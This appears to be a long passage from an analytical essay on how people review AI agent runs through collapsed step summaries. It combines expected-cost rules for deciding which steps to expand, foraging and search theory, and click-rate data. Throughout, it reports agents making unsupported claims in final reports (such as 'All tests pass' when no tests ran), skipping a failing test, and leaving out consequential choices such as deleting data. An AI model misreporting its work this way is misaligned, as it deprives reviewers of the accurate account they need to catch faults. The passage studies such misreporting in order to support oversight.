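It is unknown how many of the claims are unsupported, because the measurement failed its validation. A language model checked each claim against the log and rated 35.3 percent as unsupported. The researchers judged 99 of the claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with it on 56 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.185. The model accepted far too many claims, 67 percent of the sample compared with the researchers'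 36 percent.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the 35.3 percent, though they regard it as a lower bound. The hand-coded share can't replace it, because they chose the 99 claims to cover the model's different verdicts, not to represent all the claims. The failure is less of a problem for the omission figure, since a generous judge would credit reports with too many actions. The drift result depends on a separate step, which extracted plans from the agents' messages and passed its own manual check.

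### From final reports to step labels

All these results concern final reports, which differ from the labels in a collapsed summary. Each label covers only part of the run, so it has fewer actions to leave out. The detail is also directly beneath the label, whereas someone who reads "All tests pass" in a final report may have to search the whole log to find out whether any tests were run. The low scores for omission and recoverability are therefore poor estimates of what labels leave out.

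The problem of unsupported claims carries over better to labels that an agent writes afterwards. The same model describes its own work in both cases, and a shorter format would not stop it from writing "All tests pass" over a step in which it only searched the test files. Template labels avoid this error. "Searched for 4 patterns" is dull, but it would have been true, and a reviewer looking for a test run would have noticed there wasn't one.

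A final report can make a run sound closer to an abandoned plan than it was. This problem matters most when a display takes its step titles from the plan and never updates them, because it then shows the plan whatever the agent does. In both cases the reviewer sees a more orderly run than the one that took place. The study covers only programming agents, and most of the sessions came from one product, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

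### Choices that go unmentioned

Even an accurate label can leave out a decision that the user would have wanted to make. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, call these "consequential decisions". For example, an agent that analyzes data may drop incomplete records and so change which population the results describe. This may be reasonable, but the user needs to know about it. A label such as "Prepared the data" would be accurate but omit the dropped records.

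They built a test from 100 real programming sessions in the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. In each session, the user objected to something connected with a consequential decision, and annotators identified the decision and the evidence for it in the part of the record before the objection. In one example, an agent cleaning up at the end of a session risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. The seventh label of the payments run, "Cleaned up", could easily cover a choice like that.

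The 100 sessions show that such choices occur in ordinary work, but not how often. Sun and colleagues picked sessions in which a user had objected, so the sample leaves out sessions where nothing went wrong or the user never noticed the choice. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give a rough sense of how often such choices could arise. They found 1,148 actions that matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole directory, or about one for every five sessions. They do not report how many of these the agents mentioned, and many were probably harmless.

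Passing tests do not rule out an unmentioned choice either. In another part of the benchmark, Sun and colleagues made 500 small changes to working programs so that the programs no longer did what their documentation described. One change replaced a check for exact matches with a looser check for similar meaning, which alters what the score measures. The existing tests passed before and after every change, so a label such as "Ran the tests: all passed" would have been correct each time.

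These decisions can be hard to spot even in the full record. Sun and colleagues gave eight language models everything that had happened before the user's objection and asked them to find the decision that needed checking. Working directly from the record, the models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1. A human reviewer may know the project better than these models did, but after expanding "Cleaned up" they still have to recognize which of the deleted files mattered.

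## When expanding a step is worth the reviewer's time

Expanding a step labeled "Cleaned up" takes time, and the reviewer may still overlook the deleted file that mattered. Leaving a step closed can therefore make sense even if it might contain a fault. The decision depends on four quantities: the chance p that the step contains a fault, given its label; the chance q that the reviewer notices the fault after expanding the step; the loss L if nobody notices it; and the time c that inspection takes. L and c need the same unit, and seconds of the reviewer's time are convenient for both.

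### The expansion rule

A reviewer who leaves the step closed can expect to lose pL. A reviewer who expands it spends c for certain and still misses a fault with probability p(1 − q), so the expected cost is c + p(1 − q)L. Expanding is cheaper when

c + p(1 − q)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − q)L from both sides leaves

p × q × L > c

The left side is the expected gain from expanding the step.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same condition for people who check what software has read from financial documents. It finds that reviewing an entry is worthwhile when the chance that the entry is correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review. Substituting 1 − p for the chance that the entry is correct and p(1 − q) for r gives the rule above.

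How likely a fault must be to justify expanding a step depends on the step. Dividing both sides of the rule by qL gives p > c/(qL), so a 1 percent chance of a fault may justify opening a step that moves money but not one that rewords a comment. If c is larger than qL, expanding the step isn't worth the reviewer's time even when a fault is certain.

### From diagnosticity to the chance of a fault

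Bayes' rule combines a label's diagnosticity, D, with p₀, the share of all steps that contain a fault, to give the chance of a fault once the reviewer has read the label:

p = D p₀ / (D p₀ + 1 − p₀)

For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 steps contain a fault, and a certain label appears on half of the faulty steps and a tenth of the sound ones. Its diagnosticity is 0.5/0.1, or 5. The label appears on 5 faulty steps and 99 sound ones, so 5 of the 104 labeled steps, or 4.8 percent, are faulty, which matches the formula's result.

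### The payments run in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1 percent of an agent's steps contain a fault, that a reviewer who expands a faulty step notices the fault 70 percent of the time, and that a missed fault takes the reviewer an hour (3,600 seconds) to repair later. Expanding a step takes 30 seconds. If the step's label is uninformative, expanding it saves an expected 0.01 × 0.7 × 3,600, or about 25, seconds of repair. That is less than the 30 seconds spent expanding it, so the reviewer does better to leave the step closed.

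The same calculation applies to each of the eight steps in the payments run, so the reviewer stops at the top level. But if each step independently has a 1 percent chance of a fault, 7.7 percent of eight-step runs (1 − 0.99⁸) contain at least one. The reviewer accepts all of these faulty runs, even though the calculation for each step is correct.

A more informative label can make expanding the step worthwhile. With a diagnosticity of 5, p rises to 4.8 percent and the gain to 121 seconds, four times the time it takes to expand the step. "Skipped 1 failing test", which had a diagnosticity of 20 in the earlier invented table, would raise p to 17 percent and the gain to 424 seconds. "Updated tests" had a diagnosticity of 1, which leaves the gain at 25 seconds. In this example, expanding a step is worthwhile when p exceeds 1.2 percent, which takes a diagnosticity of only about 1.2.

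Informative labels also make unlabeled steps look safer. Suppose a label with a diagnosticity of 5 appears on half of faulty steps and a tenth of sound ones. A step without the label then has only a 0.56 percent chance of containing a fault. Expanding it would gain only 14 seconds, so the reviewer leaves it closed, even though half of all faults are in unlabeled steps. The table compares three ways of reviewing an eight-step run, with times in seconds per run.

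| Steps expanded | Average number | Faults caught | Time spent expanding | Expected loss from missed faults | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0 | 288 | 288 |
| All | 8 | 70% | 240 | 86 | 326 |
| Only those with the label | 0.8 | 35% | 25 | 187 | 212 |

Expanding only the steps with the label takes the reviewer the least time, but it catches only 35 percent of faults, because the label appears on half of them and the reviewer notices 70 percent of those. About 5 percent of runs would still pass review with a fault. Expanding everything would catch twice as many faults but take the reviewer almost two minutes more per run.

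To judge whether a reviewer who leaves most labels closed is relying too much on the agent, one must first define how much checking would be optimal. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), a study of people who inspected products with help from an AI, makes this point about overreliance on AI. It also questions whether inspectors should spend much time and effort looking for the one chocolate bar in several hundred that the AI may have missed.

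The same study notes that people often make an automated system perform worse by interfering with it, which the expansion rule leaves out. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a sound step with probability f, and each such mistake wastes K seconds, the expected time for expanding a step becomes c + (1 − p)fK. One mistaken rejection per hundred sound steps, at ten minutes each, would add about six seconds to the original 30 seconds.

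### All or none

When every label is equally uninformative and every step takes equally long to check, pqL and c are the same for every step, so either all the steps are worth expanding or none are. The rule therefore never justifies opening only two or three steps as a spot check, although this may seem like a sensible compromise.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same result for the share of an agent's actions that a person should review. If each unreviewed action does the same expected harm, the person should review every action when that harm exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. Partial review can be best if errors spread through later unreviewed actions, because each unreviewed action makes the others more dangerous. In one illustration, the expected harm per action is about a third of the review cost, and the best policy is to review about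 a fifth of actions. This argument suits approvals during a run, when a reviewer can still stop an error from spreading, but not reviews of the log afterwards.

An all-or-none rule also makes reviewers of nearly equal skill behave very differently. With the invented numbers, a reviewer who notices 82 percent of faults gains 29.5 seconds by expanding a step and should open nothing, while one who notices 85 percent gains 30.6 seconds and should open everything. As a result, the first reviewer catches no faults and the second catches 85 percent of them.

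Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove a more general result of this kind. In their model, a worker chooses how much of a task to delegate to an AI and how hard to check its output. Even though nobody in the model is biased or careless, a very small difference in the worker's ability to check can cause an abrupt switch between doing the work by hand, delegating it with checks and delegating it without any.

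### Which step to open first

If several steps are worth expanding, the reviewer has to choose an order. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a problem of this form, in which a searcher called Pandora faces closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and its own cost of opening. She can stop at any time and keeps only the best prize she has found. The problem fits a reviewer who will reject the whole run after finding one fault, since further faults would not change the verdict.

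The solution gives each box a reservation price, the size of a guaranteed prize that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. In the notation of *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, the reservation price σ satisfies

c = E[max(v − σ, 0)]

where v is the unknown prize and E means the average over its possible values. Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price first and continue down the list. She stops once her best prize exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Each price depends only on the box itself, so she can settle the order before opening anything.

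For a step worth expanding, the prize is L if the reviewer finds a fault, which happens with probability pq, and otherwise zero. The equation then gives

σ = L − c/(pq)

A step's reservation price is above zero exactly when pqL exceeds c, so the expansion rule determines which steps to open and Weitzman's rule determines their order. If all faults cause the same loss, the reviewer should start with the step that has the highest pq/c, which is the chance of finding a fault per second of checking.

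Suppose "Edited the payment module" has a 4 percent chance of hiding a fault and takes 90 seconds to check, while "Cleaned up" has a 2 percent chance and takes 20 seconds. With q at 0.7, "Cleaned up" should come first even though it is less likely to hide a fault, because it offers more than twice the chance of a discovery per second. But the better order saves only 0.7 seconds on average, because faults are so rare here that the reviewer nearly always opens both steps. The choice of which steps to open matters much more than their order, unless faults are common or the reviewer may run out of time.

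Weitzman gives an example in which the less valuable of two options is the better one to try first. A firm can develop two processes. Alpha will save either 100 or 55 with equal probability, while omega has a 20 percent chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. After research costs and delays, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7, so the firm should choose alpha if it can develop only one. If it can try both in turn, it does slightly better by starting with omega, with an expected value of 56.3 against 55.9 for starting with alpha, because it can stop searching if omega succeeds. By the same logic, a reviewer may do well to begin by checking for an unlikely but catastrophic fault, such as a payment sent twice, if finding it would settle the review.

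Olszewski and Weber, in *A More General Pandora Rule?*, point out that Weitzman's rule does not cover payoffs that depend on everything found. A reviewer who has to send the agent a complete list of corrections has this kind of payoff. Finding one fault does not end the review, so the reviewer uses the expansion rule to decide separately whether to expand each step, and the order does not change the total time.

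### When other runs are waiting

So far, a second of review has cost the reviewer one second. If other runs are waiting, it costs whatever the reviewer could have gained by spending that second on them. The marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976, deals with this situation. A forager should stay in a patch until its rate of gain there falls to the average rate for the whole environment. If all patches are alike and each takes a time b to reach, the time t to spend in a patch satisfies

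g′(t) = g(t) / (b + t)

Here g(t) is the total gain after time t in the patch, and g′(t) is the rate of gain at that moment. The right side is the average rate of gain, including travel time. A reviewer with a queue can usefully treat each whole run as a patch, so that b is the time needed to start on the next run. If the reviewer opens the most promising steps first, each further minute on a run brings a smaller expected gain.

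In the invented example, reading eight labels at two seconds each takes 16 seconds, and expanding the steps with the informative label takes another 25 on average. These 41 seconds save an expected 101 seconds, or about 2.5 seconds per second of review. When other runs are waiting, a step that takes 30 seconds to check is therefore worth expanding only if the expected gain is at least about 74 seconds. This requires a p of at least 2.9 percent, up from 1.2 percent when no other run was waiting.

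If the reviewer also needs 30 seconds to recall what each new run was about, the average falls to 1.4 and the threshold to 1.7 percent. A step with a 2 percent chance of a fault is then worth opening. Animals in patchy environments face the same tradeoff, and the theorem predicts that they stay longer in each patch when patches are farther apart.

People roughly follow the theorem. In *Research on re-searching*, participants picking berries on a screen left patches at about the predicted point, though some stayed too long. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* found that leaving times varied widely, as if foragers decided partly at random. In two human tasks, the variability was the same whether patches were rich or poor. Reviewers will therefore probably open some steps that they should skip under the rule, and skip some that they should open.

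Berry pickers can see their gain slowing, but a reviewer looking for faults usually sees no gain from start to finish, because most of the steps they open are sound. The reviewer therefore has to infer from the labels whether the rest of the run is worth more time. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*, notes that the standard patch model assumes a completely informed forager, who does not use anything learned while foraging. A reviewer starts with much less information and learns from each step.

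### Faults that spread between steps

The 7.7 percent figure is correct only if faults in different steps are independent, but an agent builds on its own mistakes. If faults always came in pairs and 1 percent of steps were still faulty, only 4 percent of eight-step runs would contain a fault, and the reviewer would have two chances to find it. In the payments run, the skipped test is visible under "Updated tests" and perhaps also in the test results under "Ran the tests again", so a reviewer who has opened one of these steps gains less from opening the other.

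*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced faults through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The first fault typically entered 18 percent of the way through the run, and its visible symptom appeared a median of 67 percent of the run later. In an eight-step run, this would put the fault in the second step and the symptom near the end. A label's position may therefore be a clue to p, and early steps may deserve more suspicion even when they look like routine preparation.

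In 72 percent of these runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. A reviewer could have found this evidence, but only by opening the right step. The annotator was a language model, Claude, which rated its confidence as high for fewer than half of the runs. Every run had failed, so the study can't show how common faults are in ordinary runs.

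*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of when an agent should pause for its user to check its work. In this model, once a step goes wrong, every later state counts as wrong too. A user who finds a bad state goes back to the last one they verified and inspects each step until they reach the first error. The agent then redoes the work from there. The model works backward from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time.

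In an example with five steps, the agent has a 70 percent chance of getting each of the first two steps right and an 85 or 90 percent chance on the others. Once the user has verified the first step, it is best to check again after the second, third and fifth. The user checks less often where the agent is more reliable, so partial review can be the best choice.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people and a simulated agent that made planned mistakes. Checks at the recommended points cut completion time by 13.5 percent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The system prompted these checks, so the experiment shows that well-timed checks help but not whether people would choose the same moments themselves.

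The model also assumes that if a state looks correct, every step before it was correct. This assumption fails in the payments run, where the second round of tests looks clean only because of the skipped test.

### Not knowing p and q

The rule is exact, but the reviewer has to guess its inputs. With the invented numbers, the reviewer should expand nothing if p is 1.0 percent and everything if p is 1.3 percent. Estimating a rate near 1 percent with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points requires checking about 10,000 steps. Few reviewers will have done this for one agent, let alone for each kind of label.

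Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from an agent's results on standard tests and updating the estimate after each success or failure. Suppose a reviewer's starting belief carries the same weight as seeing one faulty step in 100. Finding another faulty step raises the estimated fault rate to 2 in 101, or about 2 percent, and the gain from expanding a step rises from 25 to 50 seconds. That one discovery is enough to change the best policy from opening no steps to opening every step. But a reviewer who opens no steps may never find the fault, and experience with many reviews can distort the estimate in other ways.

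A reviewer also has a reason to open a step that fails the expansion rule if it can provide information about other steps. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a box whose contents are correlated with those of other boxes should be opened earlier because it provides information about them, but he could not turn the idea into a simple rule. A reviewer who will see hundreds of runs from the same agent could learn p from a few early inspections, even if each one loses five seconds.

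The value of q is equally uncertain. Before building their model, Zhou and colleagues watched eight people review five tasks each. In five of the 40 trials, the participant failed to identify an error. Two of these trials involved hotel bookings, where it was unclear what counted as wrong. In the other three, which used a cooking game, people saw that the result was wrong but could not find the first mistake because they had expected the agent to correct itself later. The agents' most frequent error was a mismatch between the listed action and the real one, such as a label about clicking July 4 above a screenshot with July 9 selected. The label alone doesn't reveal the error, but a reviewer who opens the step and compares the label with the screenshot has a good chance of noticing it.

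A reviewer who accepts a run because it looks good enough makes none of these estimates. The rule can still help us judge how much that habit hurts the review.

### Losses that fall on others

In the payments example, L was an hour of the reviewer's own time. But a faulty payments program also harms customers, colleagues and the company. Suppose a missed fault wastes ten hours in total, including one hour of the reviewer's time. Expanding an uninformative label takes 30 seconds and saves the reviewer only 25 on average, so the reviewer leaves it closed. Counting everyone's time, expanding it would save 252 seconds on average. A reviewer who opens none of the eight steps therefore saves less than a minute, while the group as a whole loses about half an hour on average.

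Huang and colleagues model these interests separately. In their main illustration, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also gives the worker's effort only 30 percent of the weight the worker gives it. Under the expansion rule, the institution would want a step opened at about a sixth of the fault probability at which the worker would open it. Huang and colleagues also show that a worker who checks poorly can rationally delegate too much, and that the institution may then be worse off than it was without AI.

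*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that even a conscientious code reviewer has reason to review superficially when the consequences of a missed defect seem remote. Stakes also mattered in one experiment from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), in which 114 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

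Making the answer easier to check, by drawing the AI's proposed path on the maze, had an estimated effect more than twice that of the larger bonus. In a small follow-up, the display also marked in blue the part of the path after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. These results support the rule's prediction that people check more when L rises or c falls. However, the participants had only one question to check and knew what a wrong answer would look like, and a reviewer looking for an unnamed fault has neither advantage.

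As agents become cheaper to run, faults that aren't worth looking for individually can add up. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, which creates pressure to deploy unverified work and let hidden risks accumulate. At the invented fault rate, a team that accepts 1,000 eight-step runs after reading only the top level of each summary accepts about 77 faulty ones.

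*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that can pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that discourage an agent from pursuing a measured score instead of useful work. In the model, if all firms check more, production and wages rise, which reduces the return each owner had expected. Extra verification is therefore not automatically an improvement, and companies do not necessarily buy too little of it. But moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification raises welfare in the same model. For a software team, this would mean running slightly fewer agents and checking more of what they do.

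## How often people open hidden or lower-ranked content

Most people leave most hidden content closed. Studies of search engines, Wikipedia and web browsers have measured the expansion rate, which is how often people open content that takes an extra click to see when they have the chance. The rate is usually below 15 percent and sometimes below 2 percent. Such a low rate may be harmless or worrying, depending on why people left the content closed.

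### Three reasons for leaving content closed

People sometimes leave hidden or lower-ranked content unopened because they have already found their answer at the top level. Someone who wants to know a mountain's height and reads it on the results page has no need to click. Search researchers call this good abandonment. Other people don't open the content because its label makes it look useless or tedious, or because they never notice it.

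All three could happen in the payments run. A reviewer who only wants to know whether the agent has finished can learn that from "Committed the changes". Another, who wants to know whether the repair is sound, may read "Updated tests", see nothing odd and move on. A third, new to the display, may think the eight lines are the whole record. A log of clicks looks the same in each case, although a clearer label would help only the second reviewer and a more visible button only the third.

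Good abandonment needs a stricter standard in a review than in a search. A searcher is usually the best judge of whether they found what they wanted, but a satisfied reviewer may still have approved a faulty program. Leaving a step closed therefore counts as good abandonment only if the top level gave the reviewer enough evidence to judge the step.

### Lower-ranked search results

The longest record comes from web search, where few clicks go past the first page of results. According to O'Reilly's *Click Tracking*, AOL search logs leaked in August 2006 show that the first ten results received 89.71 percent of all clicks and the next ten, normally on the second page, received 4.37 percent. *Follow the Clicks* (2014) reports a similar split for searches on US government websites, with 92 percent of clicks on the first page and 6 percent on the second. Ahrefs' *almost all clicks happen in the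 top 10 results* reports that the top ten consistently received at least 95.63 percent of mobile clicks on Google in the two years to 2025. Clicks also fall with rank within the first page. Search Engine Journal's *Over 25% of People Click the First Google Search Result* cites click rates from the search analytics company Sistrix of 28.5 percent for the first result, 15 percent for the second and 2.5 percent for the tenth.

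Apart from the Sistrix rates, these are shares of clicks, so they leave out everyone who clicked nothing, including people who turned to the second page and found nothing there to click. Semrush, which like Ahrefs sells search data, counted moves to the next page of results and found them in 0.9 percent of its data set.

Ignoring lower search results is often sensible, since search engines are designed to put the best ones first. But people may also click the top result just because it is at the top. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) tried to separate the two explanations by recording the eye movements of Cornell students as they used Google to answer ten questions.

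In the first phase, which produced usable eye-tracking recordings for 29 students, the students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. Before clicking the first result, they had looked at the second 57 percent of the time and at the sixth only 4 percent. A click log would record both as unclicked, so it would not show that students had often considered the second and passed over it. Typically only the first five or six results were visible without scrolling.

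For the second phase, Joachims and colleagues recruited 22 more students and secretly changed the order of results for some of them, swapping the top two for one group and reversing the whole list for another. Separate judges rated how promising each result's description was. Across the normal and swapped lists, when the judges preferred the first description, students clicked only the first result 34 times and only the second twice. When the judges preferred the second, students still clicked only the first result 15 times and only the second 9 times. The researchers suspected that students trusted Google's ranking. But students did not follow it blindly, since reversing the whole list moved the average position of a clicked result from 2.66 to 4.03.

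Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated a companion study to the experiment with 25 German students in April 2016 (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). Position still influenced where the students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked. When the list was reversed, about half of the students found and clicked Google's top result at the bottom. Students spent 37.6 seconds on a reversed page, compared with 16.5 on a normal one. Each group had only about eight students, and most participants studied library science or related subjects, so they may have been better than average at searching.

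Unlike search results, a collapsed summary lists steps in the order the agent took them. "Read 14 files" is at the top because it happened first, so its position doesn't show that it matters, and a reviewer has less reason than a searcher to trust the order. The effect of the screen's edge is more likely to carry over, because in a run with hundreds of steps, the later labels may be below the edge, like the sixth search result. The reversed lists also suggest that people look more carefully when a page seems wrong. The payments summary reads like a competent repair, so it would not prompt a closer look.

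### AI summaries and the sources of AI answers

Google now puts an AI-written summary above the results of many searches, which makes the results a second layer. Pew Research Center (2025) analyzed the browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to share them. The data covered 68,879 Google searches in March 2025, of which 12,593 produced a summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary and on 8 percent of visits to pages with one. When there was a summary, they clicked a source inside it on only 1 percent of visits. The 1 percent figure may be slightly low, because Pew checked only the first three sources of each summary.

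Good abandonment probably explains part of the gap. Pew Research Center found that people ended their browsing session after 26 percent of pages with a summary and 16 percent of pages without one, as one would expect if the summaries answered more of their questions. But the records don't show whether people left satisfied or gave up. The searches that produced summaries also differed from those that didn't. Summaries appeared for 60 percent of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but only 8 percent of searches of one or two words, so they may have appeared more often when people needed a quick fact.

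*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same two click rates and reports that the difference remained significant after controlling for key attributes of the query. Google rejected Pew's findings, calling the methodology flawed and the set of searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. One real weakness is that Pew reran the searches in April to see what each page contained, and the summaries may have changed since the participants saw them.

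Chatbots show more clearly why satisfaction is hard to interpret. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems* (2026) describes a user study of how people treat the references in chatbot answers. Participants checked references most with ChatGPT, where the hover rate was about 22 percent and the click rate about 12 percent. They often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, and most gave high satisfaction scores, even to systems with less accurate references, such as Qwen.

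Many of these cases would count as good abandonment if the only test were whether participants were satisfied with the answer, but the participants had not confirmed that it was right. A reviewer who feels satisfied with a collapsed summary is in much the same position.

### References and collapsed sections on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's references exist partly to let readers check the text, so they resemble an agent's log more than most search results do. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) recorded how readers of the English edition used references over four weeks in March and April 2019. Readers clicked a reference in 0.29 percent of page views, with rates of 0.56 percent on desktop and 0.13 percent on mobile. Desktop readers hovered over a footnote number, which shows the source in a pop-up, in 1.4 percent of views. Because Wikipedia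 is so large, the clicks still total more than 14 million in a month, according to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on how people use the site.

Many of the readers who clicked nothing had probably found what they wanted in the article. Piccardi and colleagues matched short articles with long ones on similar topics and found that the average click rate on references was 0.68 percent for the short articles and 0.27 percent for the long ones. Readers also clicked less on references in 120,000 articles after those articles had grown over about six months. Among articles of nearly equal length, readers clicked more references in those of lower quality, so the longer distance to the reference list at the bottom of a long article doesn't fully explain the pattern. People most likely turn to the references when the article doesn't contain the information they want.

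If so, many of the clicks were attempts to learn more and had little to do with checking. References about births, deaths and marriages were especially popular. The pattern is dangerous in reviews of agent runs, because a fuller summary may only be better written, whereas a better Wikipedia article gives readers a sound reason to stop. If reviewers respond to completeness as Wikipedia's readers seem to, an agent that writes a convincing account will get less scrutiny whether or not its work is sound.

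Desktop readers who opened one layer often continued to the next. Right after a page loaded, the chance that a reader's next action would be a given kind of citation use was at most 1.2 percent. After a reader clicked a footnote number, which leads to the full reference, the chance of clicking through to the source was 34 percent on desktop and 0.5 percent on mobile. The desktop readers who clicked a footnote number may have already intended to reach the source, so this doesn't prove that an intermediate layer encourages people to go deeper.

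Wikipedia's mobile site also hides the sections of an article under their headings until a reader taps them, much like a collapsed summary. In 2015 its developers were unsure how to interpret data on the use of these sections. A task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public work tracker for Wikipedia's software, mentions the possibility that readers did not know they could open them. The developers therefore showed 0.05 percent of mobile users every section already open and kept the collapsed view for a comparison group of the same size. They planned to treat readers who never scrolled down to the headings as satisfied with the introduction. This is a reasonable way to look for good abandonment, but it would also count readers who gave up early as satisfied.

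A later task on Wikimedia Phabricator says the analysis suggested that people read more when sections were open. The comparison is loose because the developers had to compare sections that readers scrolled into view with sections they deliberately opened, and readers can scroll past a section without reading it.

The same test showed that readers' interest varied between the sections of an article. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Make it possible to A/B test different section headings on mobile web* proposed measuring how much the wording of headings mattered, for example by comparing "epidemiology" with "frequency" in articles about diseases. This would have shown whether readers skipped a section because its heading was unhelpful or because its content didn't interest them, but the proposal was declined.

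### Details behind browser warnings

People who see a browser warning are the closest of these groups to a reviewer, because they have been told that something may be wrong. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied several kinds of warning in Chrome and Firefox. One kind appears when the browser can't verify a website's certificate, the digital document that proves the site's identity. The cause may be an attack or a harmless mistake by the site's owner. Users could leave or continue to the site, and both browsers offered more information behind a link or button.

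Few people opened the extra details in browser certificate warnings. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6 percent of 16.7 million warnings. Firefox users never clicked "Technical Details" in a sample of 10,976 warnings. Firefox showed a second window to users who chose to continue, and 3 percent of those who saw it clicked "View Certificate".

Some people had good reasons not to open the explanation. Chrome briefly described the problem in the warning itself, and many people may have recognized a site they knew was safe. Akhawe and Felt couldn't tell false alarms from real attacks. But Chrome users continued past 70.2 percent of these warnings, so in about two-thirds of cases or more they accepted the risk without asking for an explanation. Nearly half of those who continued did so within 1.5 seconds, which left little time to weigh the evidence.

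Where the browsers put the details seems to have mattered more than whether the details were available. Chrome named the type of error in the main text, and its users continued past 81.8 percent of warnings about an unrecognized certificate issuer but only 57.4 percent of those about an expired certificate. Firefox showed it in the second window, where people confirmed their decision about 80 to 88 percent of the time for all the common types. The comparison isn't exact, because Firefox users had already clicked twice to reach the site by then and most had probably made up their minds. Akhawe and Felt still advise designers not to put a detail that matters to the decision behind a "more information" link, and a skipped test is such a detail for someone reviewing an agent's run.

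### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The table gives the main figures with what each one is a share of.

| What people opened | People and period | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results after the first ten (O'Reilly) | AOL users, logs leaked in 2006 | Clicks on results | 10.3% |
| Search results after the first page (*Follow the Clicks*) | Users of US government site search, 2014 | Clicks on results | 8% |
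| Search results after the first ten (Ahrefs) | Google users on mobile, two years to 2025 | Clicks on results | At most 4.4% |
| Ordinary results, no AI summary (Pew Research Center) | 900 US adults, March 2025 | Visits to results pages | 15% |
| Ordinary results below an AI summary (Pew Research Center) | Same | Visits to results pages | 8% |
| Sources inside an AI summary (Pew Research Center) | Same | Visits to pages with a summary | 1% |
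| References in ChatGPT's answers (*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*) | User study published in 2026 | Click rate as reported | About 12% |
| Wikipedia references (Piccardi and colleagues) | Readers of the English edition, spring 2019 | Page views | 0.29% |
| "Help me understand" (Akhawe and Felt) | Chrome users, spring 2013 | Certificate warnings | 1.6% |
| "Technical Details" (Akhawe and Felt) | Firefox users, summer 2013 | Certificate warnings | 0% |
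| "View Certificate" (Akhawe and Felt) | Firefox users, May 2013 | Views of the second window | 3% |

The rates in the last column are shares of different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The 8 percent for government websites is a share of clicks, while the 8 percent for results below an AI summary is a share of visits. People who searched the government sites and left without clicking don't affect the first figure.

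Expansion rates also depend on whether they count items or whole pages. Suppose a reviewer opens each step of a run with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others. The reviewer then opens at least one step in 57 percent of eight-step runs (1 − 0.9⁸), and could accurately be described as opening few steps or as looking beneath the summary in most runs. Most of the rates in the table for Wikipedia and Google are for whole pages, each with several links, so the rate for any one link would be lower still.

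The same set of clicks can produce different averages. Piccardi and colleagues calculated a desktop click rate of 0.56 percent when they weighted every page view equally, but 1.1 percent when they weighted every article equally, which gives more weight to articles that few people read.

Differing definitions cause larger disagreements between estimates. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Zero Click Google Study Puts Zero Clicks At 25%, Not 65%* compares two estimates of how many Google searches end without a click. One is from Semrush, which put people who refined or extended their search in a separate category. iPullRank's *What 13 Billion Google Searches Reveal About Zero-Click Behavior* gives a figure of 37.8 percent for searches with one query and no click. It attributes the missing clicks to people who had already found their answer, but people who gave up would have left the same record.

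People also open things for reasons other than checking for faults. Someone may open the settings in a cookie notice to refuse tracking, or click a reference to read the whole book.

### Whether reviewers would open more

There are good reasons to expect higher rates from reviewers. They have a duty to check, which hardly any of the people in the table had. Piccardi and colleagues removed Wikipedia's editors from their data to study ordinary readers, which excluded many of the people most likely to open a reference to see whether it supports the text. A reviewer may also have to repair the damage from a missed fault, whereas a reader who trusts a wrong date in an encyclopedia is rarely harmed by it.

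Opening a step is usually easier as well, since the reviewer doesn't have to leave the page. People in both the Wikipedia and chatbot studies hovered over references about twice as often as they clicked them, or more. This suggests that people look at more when it takes less effort, though some of the hovering may have been accidental.

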